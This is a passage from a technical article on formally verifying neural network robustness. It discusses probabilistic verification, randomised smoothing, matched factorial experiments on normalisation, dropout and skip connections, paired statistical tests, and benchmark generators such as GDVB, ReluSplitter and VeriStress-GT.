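A probabilistic guarantee means that a property holds with at least a given probability when inputs come from a stated distribution. The retrained two-neuron network from the first section, with a constant of 1.9, is not robust because it predicts B at (1, 1). Its wrong predictions lie in a strip where $x_2$ is above 0.95 and $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, which makes up about 2.5% of the square. If inputs are uniformly distributed over the square, the network is right about 97.5% of the time. It would meet a 95% requirement, but an attacker could still choose a point in the strip.

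*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) adapts branch and bound to this kind of property. For each case, the verifier computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability that an input falls into that case and satisfies the property. If there are two cases, with limits of 0.60 to 0.62 and 0.36 to 0.37, the total probability is between 0.96 and 0.99, which meets a 95% requirement. If the totals don't settle whether the requirement is met, the verifier splits the case with the widest gap between its limits. In practice it estimates these limits by sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

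The tests used images with small random noise, a 95% requirement and a two-minute limit. The results also help separate the effect of skip connections from that of input size. The table compares one version of BaB-prob, which splits on neurons, with PV, an existing method that splits the input ranges. Each figure is the share of problems for which the method reached an answer, whether yes or no.

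| Benchmark | Inputs | Skip connections | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | No | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | Yes | 100% | 95.0% |
| CORA benchmark | 784–3,072 | No | 17.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | Yes | 7.0% | 52.0% |

PV did better on both benchmarks with few inputs, and BaB-prob did better on both benchmarks with many inputs, whether or not the networks had skip connections. An engineer who compared only ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 might have attributed the reversal to the residual architecture.

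Large networks remained hard to verify even when a probabilistic result was accepted. Another version of BaB-prob did best on the CIFAR-100 ResNets but still left 43% of the problems unsettled. On plain CIFAR-10 networks with 32 channels, the same version settled 97% of problems with two hidden layers, 63% with three and 33% with four.

Methods based only on sampling avoid this difficulty because they run the network without analysing its layers. The conformal method in NNV is one example, and it probably explains NNV's high CIFAR-100 score in 2025. A newer verifier from the same group, n2v, also includes a sampling method. On YOLO, NNV reported 71 proofs, ten more than α,β-CROWN. These may also be probabilistic, so an engineer should check which method produced them before relying on them.

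Randomised smoothing also works with any architecture, and it does protect against an attacker, but the guarantee covers a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common prediction. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and sampling shows, with high confidence, that the leading class wins with probability at least $p > 1/2$. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

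$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The engineer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for each image.

This radius measures Euclidean distance, so it can't be compared directly with the $\varepsilon$ of a box, which limits the change to each input separately. If all 150,528 inputs of VGG-16 change by $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean length of the change is $388\,\varepsilon$. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers a box with $\varepsilon$ of at most about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

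## Testing transfer with matched networks

Published comparisons between plain and residual networks usually change the dataset, depth, training method and choice of images as well as the architecture. An engineer can avoid this by training matched networks, which differ only in whether they have batch normalisation, dropout and skip connections, and running the same verifier on all of them.

### Training all eight combinations

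Batch normalisation, dropout and skip connections can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Testing all of them is called a factorial design. The dataset, the network's depth and width, the training method, the test images, the radius and the verifier's time limit stay the same. The engineer trains each combination with five different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples, giving 40 networks. With 200 images and a limit of 100 seconds per instance, verifying them all takes at most about 222 hours on one machine.

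The training method has to stay fixed because it can greatly affect verification time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares two convolutional networks with the same architecture but different training, and one took about 100 times as long to verify as the other. The network that was faster to verify had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 of them were possibly unstable.

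Batch normalisation should come directly after each linear or convolutional layer, so that the engineer can fold it into that layer. Once the engineer has done this and deleted dropout, the four networks without skip connections have identical structures and differ only in their weights. The same is true of the four with skip connections. Any difference in results within either group therefore comes from the weights, not from how well the verifier supports a layer. Skip connections remain in the network file, so their measured effect includes both the change in weights and the change in how the verifier calculates bounds.

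The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is an exception to keeping everything fixed. Batch normalisation allows larger steps, so a rate chosen for a normalised network may be too high for a plain one. A fairer comparison gives every combination the same number of tuning trials, on images not used in the final test.

Adding one component at a time to a plain network would take only four combinations, but it would miss cases where the effect of one component depends on another. The percentages in this table are invented. Each gives the share of 200 images that a verifier proves robust for one network with that combination of components. All eight networks classify these images correctly.

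| Other components | Without normalisation | With normalisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Dropout | 68% | 61% | −7 points |
| Skip connections | 60% | 64% | +4 points |
| Dropout and skip connections | 59% | 62% | +3 points |

Normalisation makes proof harder in networks without skip connections and easier in networks with them. On average it lowers the share by 2 points here, but that average doesn't describe any of the four cases. The last two rows are the relevant ones for a ResNet.

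### What to measure

The engineer should report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, with every verification result. Verified error can fall simply because a network classifies more images correctly, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment with batch normalisation. The engineer should therefore report both the verified error on an unselected sample and the share of images verified among those that all the networks classify correctly.

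| Measure | How to keep it comparable |
|---|---|
| Unstable neurons | Use one bounding method and one radius, and report both the number and the share |
| Bound gap | Divide by the size of the margin, and report the median |
| Verified error | Use the same verifier, time limit and images |
| Solve rate | Report proofs and counterexamples separately |
| Time | Include timeouts, and state how they count |

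The bound gap is the difference between the smallest margin that sampling or an attack finds and the lower bound that the verifier computes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 also multiplies this gap by 10, although no prediction changes, so the gap has to be divided by the margin. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the smallest margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −1.5, so the relative gap is $(0.5+1.5)/0.5 = 4$. The linear relaxation gives a bound of −0.5, so its relative gap is 2. A margin close to zero makes the ratio very large, so the median is safer than the average.

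### Depths at which both versions train

The main difficulty with this design is that a deep network may not train without normalisation or skip connections. In an untrained plain network, each layer multiplies the average squared size of the values by some factor. Over 50 layers, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the average to about 0.00001 of its original size, and a factor of 1.2 enlarges it about 9,000 times. Careful starting weights can bring the factor close to 1, but training then changes the weights, whereas batch normalisation resets the scale at every layer.

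Skip connections alone do not solve the scaling problem. If each branch's output is as large as its input and uncorrelated with it, the average squared activation doubles at every block and grows by a factor of about $10^{15}$ over 50 blocks. Multiplying each branch's output by $1/\sqrt{50}$ limits the total growth to a factor of 2.7. An engineer who trains residual networks without normalisation using such a correction should also use it in the normalised ones.

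Batch normalisation alone is not always enough to train a deep network well. In the 2015 experiments that introduced ResNets, a 56-layer network with batch normalisation but no skip connections had a higher error on its training images than a 20-layer one.

The comparison is therefore possible only at depths where both versions train. Before running any verifier, the engineer can train all eight combinations at several depths and keep those where clean accuracy differs by no more than, say, 2 points. Suppose a plain network reaches 75% at 8 layers and 40% at 30 layers, while the residual version reaches 76% and 85%. Only the 8-layer pair can be compared fairly, because at 30 layers a difference in verified error would mostly reflect the plain network's failure to learn.

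Some pairs may still be comparable at greater depths. For example, a 30-layer residual network with normalisation may train well with or without dropout, so the engineer can test dropout there. Even if normalisation lowers the solve rate at 8 layers, its effect in a 50-layer ResNet remains unknown. Measuring the effect at several depths where both networks train well shows whether it grows or shrinks over that range.

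Failed training runs also belong in the results. If three of five seeds fail without normalisation, the two surviving networks may be unusual.

### A paired test

All the networks face the same images, so the engineer can compare them image by image. Take the first row of the invented results, where the verifier proves robustness for 140 of 200 images without normalisation and 124 with it. Suppose the images divide as follows:

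| | Proved with normalisation | Not proved with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Proved without normalisation | 110 | 30 |
| Not proved without normalisation | 14 | 46 |

McNemar's test uses only the 44 images on which the two results differ. If normalisation made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side. With $b=30$ and $c=14$, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{16^2}{44} \approx 5.8.$$

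Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1.6% of the time, and the usual threshold of 3.84 corresponds to 5%. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only 140 with 124 would give 2.9, below the threshold. Pairing helps because some images are easy or hard for both networks, and McNemar's test removes that shared variation. The estimated difference is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14.

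This result applies to two particular networks. Testing more images would make the estimate for those two more precise, but would not show what happens after retraining. Suppose that in five pairs of networks, normalisation lowers the share of proofs by 8, −3, 5, −6 and 1 points (negative numbers are increases). The average drop is 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 8, so the first pair's 8-point drop was misleading. If the drops were 8, 6, 9, 5 and 7 points, the average would be 7, with an interval from 5 to 9. Combining the 1,000 image results in one McNemar test would be wrong, because all 200 results from a pair depend on the same two training runs.

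Retraining can also change how verifiers compare. Xu, Shriver and colleagues, in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (2020), trained five versions of each network in a set of 44 problems based on the steering network DAVE-2. Neurify solved an average of 19.2 problems, and ERAN with DeepPoly averaged 18.4. Neurify's count had a standard deviation of 2.6 across the five versions, which is larger than the gap between the two verifiers.

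### GDVB: varying many factors systematically

Xu and colleagues built these problems with GDVB, a program that generates variants of a verification problem. It changes seven factors: the number of neurons, fully connected layers, convolutional layers and inputs, the range of the inputs, and the size and position of the input set that the property covers. R4V changes the architecture and trains each new network by distillation.

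For DAVE-2, the chosen settings allow 112,500 combinations before exclusions. GDVB reduces these to 44 problems by using a covering array, a much smaller set in which every allowed pair of settings appears at least once. Training took 158 hours of computing time and running nine verifiers took 772, but the team ran the work in parallel and finished in 7.9 hours.

The team also generated 30 problems from an MNIST network. Neurify and the DeepPoly version of ERAN came first and second on both sets, and among the other verifiers only Planet and Reluplex swapped places. The results also suggest why verifiers differ, as Reluplex handled several fully connected layers but had trouble with larger networks and with convolutions.

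GDVB's seven factors do not include batch normalisation, dropout or skip connections. The program accepts new factors, but someone would have to write code to add or remove each component. Distillation would help match the eight networks' accuracy, although networks trained to copy a teacher may have different weights from ordinarily trained ones. GDVB also needs rules to exclude combinations that train poorly. For example, removing every convolutional layer can make the fully connected layers too large to train easily.

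With only three components, a covering array is a poor substitute for all eight combinations. Four networks can cover every pair of settings if one has all three components and the others have one each. In the invented table, the network with all three has a share of 62%, and those with only normalisation, only dropout and only skip connections have shares of 62%, 68% and 60%. The two networks with dropout average 65% and the two without it average 61%, so dropout appears to raise the share by 4 points. In the full table, it lowers the share by 1 or 2 points in every comparison. The results differ because the four-network design can't separate the effect of dropout from the interaction between normalisation and skip connections.

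### ReluSplitter: changing difficulty but not the function

ReluSplitter, the rewriting tool from the first section, changes how hard a network is to verify without changing its function, whereas retraining changes both. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), tested it on more kinds of network than the competition benchmark contains, including the residual networks of the SRI ResNet benchmark. The rewriting works on networks with skip connections because it replaces one fully connected or convolutional layer at a time and leaves the other connections unchanged.

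The rewriting adds neurons and a layer, which could slow a verifier even if instability had no effect. Li and Nguyen therefore made a control copy of each network with the same added structure but no added instability. It splits a neuron using an identity such as

$$\max(0,z) = \max(0,\,0.3z) + \max(0,\,0.7z),$$

in which both new neurons switch at the same point as the original. A stable neuron therefore stays stable.

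The table compares the convolutional benchmark Oval21 with SRI ResNet. Each figure is the destabilised network's slowdown minus the control's, in multiples of the original time. A value of 1 means instability added as much time as the original problem took.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Average | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.86 | 0.79 | 24.87 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 8.72 | 1.49 | 44.45 |
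| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.17 | 0.00 | 185.25 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 3.87 | 0.68 | 78.37 |

Extra instability can therefore slow verification of residual networks too. The median effect was smaller than on Oval21, but the residual networks were larger (about 11,000 neurons, compared with 600 to 2,000), and Li and Nguyen split only the first ReLU layer. Many of the original instances were also so easy that loading the software took most of the time. The average for α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet is hard to interpret because the verifier timed out on some control copies, even though it solved both the original and the destabilised versions.

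Across the two benchmarks, 55 destabilised instances timed out for at least one verifier. Only seven of them became solvable with a limit of 20 minutes. On a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, all four verifiers solved all 41 original instances. After the rewriting, Marabou timed out on 13 instances, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none.

The study includes networks with skip connections but does not compare them with matched networks that lack them, and it does not examine batch normalisation or dropout. ReluSplitter can still help explain the result of a matched test. Suppose the normalised network has more unstable neurons and takes longer to verify. The engineer can destabilise neurons in the unnormalised network until the counts match. If the verification times then match too, and the control copy is no slower than the original, instability is a plausible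 explanation for the difference.

### VeriStress-GT: networks with known answers

When a verifier times out on a trained network, the engineer usually cannot tell whether the property is true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, address this with VeriStress-GT, a framework that constructs networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument. One construction relies on the fact that

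$$\max(0,\,s+1) - \max(0,\,s-1) \ \ge\ 0$$

for every $s$. If $s$ ranges from −2 to 2, both ReLUs are unstable. Interval arithmetic puts the first term in [0, 3] and the second in [0, 1], so it gives −1 as the lower bound on the difference. The error has the same cause as in the residual block $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. A network can add up thousands of such differences and still be robust by design.

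The team ran five verifiers on 225 instances, all labelled robust, with a limit of 10 minutes each and no graphics card.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

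The team attributes many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network is robust. The labels are slightly less certain for 22 instances with polynomial networks, because the check that the decision boundary stays outside the input set was a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss a crossing.

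A program that always output "robust" would get all 225 instances right, so a test of soundness also needs false properties. When Troxell and colleagues tested networks known not to be robust, they found a bug in one verifier. For a property with several possible violations, the program could report the result of only the last one it checked, and so certify a network that had a counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) also supplies false properties.

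The framework includes a Difficulty Profile, five numbers that describe an instance without using any verifier's internal data. They are easy to work out for the two-neuron network from the first section:

| Component | Meaning | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | Smallest margin among sampled inputs | 0.5 |
| Relative interval gap | Looseness of the interval bound, relative to that margin | 4 |
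| Unstable fraction | Share of neurons that interval bounds cannot show to be stable | 0.5 |
| Local-region complexity | Logarithm of the number of different slopes found by sampling | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ |
| Effective gradient dimension | Number of inputs that the margin effectively depends on | 1.5 |

The last value is an average because the margin has a different formula on each half of the square. It is $x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$ on one half, where it depends equally on both inputs, and $2.5 - 2x_2$ on the other, where it depends only on $x_2$.

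Troxell and colleagues found that the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small. A matched test that counted only unstable neurons could therefore miss the reason for a difference. In one family of instances, verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew, although the local-region complexity was zero.

None of the framework's constructions uses batch normalisation or dropout, and the team leaves residual networks to future work. The Difficulty Profile can still describe all eight trained networks, since it needs only sampled inputs, gradients and interval bounds. For the residual networks, the engineer should also calculate the gap and the unstable fraction with linear relaxation, because interval bounds alone could make these networks look harder than they are for a verifier with tighter bounds.

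For one of their constructions, Troxell and colleagues use mixed-integer programming to calculate the exact radius at which robustness ends in small ReLU networks. The same method works with folded normalisation and skip connections, because the network stays piecewise linear. As a control, an engineer could set every instance's radius to 90% of its own limit. Every property would then be true and equally close to failing relative to its limit, so any remaining difference in solve rate would reflect how hard the proofs are. The networks in this construction had only 50 inputs and hidden layers of at most 100 neurons, so the control is feasible only for small networks.

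### How a matched test can mislead

A timeout is easy to mistake for a lack of robustness. Suppose the results behind the invented paired test were as follows:

| | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 140 | 50 | 10 | 70–75% |
| With normalisation | 124 | 26 | 50 | 62–87% |

The verifier proves robustness on more instances for the network without normalisation, but the normalised network could be more robust. McNemar's test on the proofs establishes only a difference in what this verifier can prove within this time limit. To learn more about robustness, the engineer can run the timed-out instances for longer and report the range of possible robustness values for each network.

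Average times can be misleading if they cover only solved instances. Suppose a verifier solves 100 easy images in 5 seconds each on one network. On another, it solves the same 100 just as quickly, plus 50 harder ones in 60 seconds each. The average rises from 5 to 23 seconds, although the second result is better. Comparing times only on instances solved for both networks avoids this problem but leaves out the hardest cases. A common alternative is to count each unsolved instance as twice the time limit.

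The choice of images can also favour one network. If the engineer keeps only images that the verifier could not verify on the plain network, the other network will seem easier to verify, even if it is another plain network trained with a different seed. The engineer should choose the images before running the verifier on any network.

Tuning the verifier for only one kind of network can skew the comparison. A team might spend several weeks adjusting the batch size, bounding method and splitting rule for plain networks, then run residual networks with the same settings. Skip connections require extra memory, so a batch size that suits the plain network may make the verifier crash on the residual one. The results should therefore list crashes in their own column. The team can use default settings for every network, or tune the verifier for each network for the same amount of time, using images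 that are not in the test.

It is useful to test the matched networks with a simpler verifier as well. Ladner and colleagues include a statement from Konstantin Kaulen that he built SuperSimple partly because leading verifiers are complex to configure. SuperSimple has no splitting rule to tune. If two matched networks give different results under α,β-CROWN but not under SuperSimple, the cause may be the branch-and-bound settings, and the engineer should try other settings before attributing the difference to the architecture.
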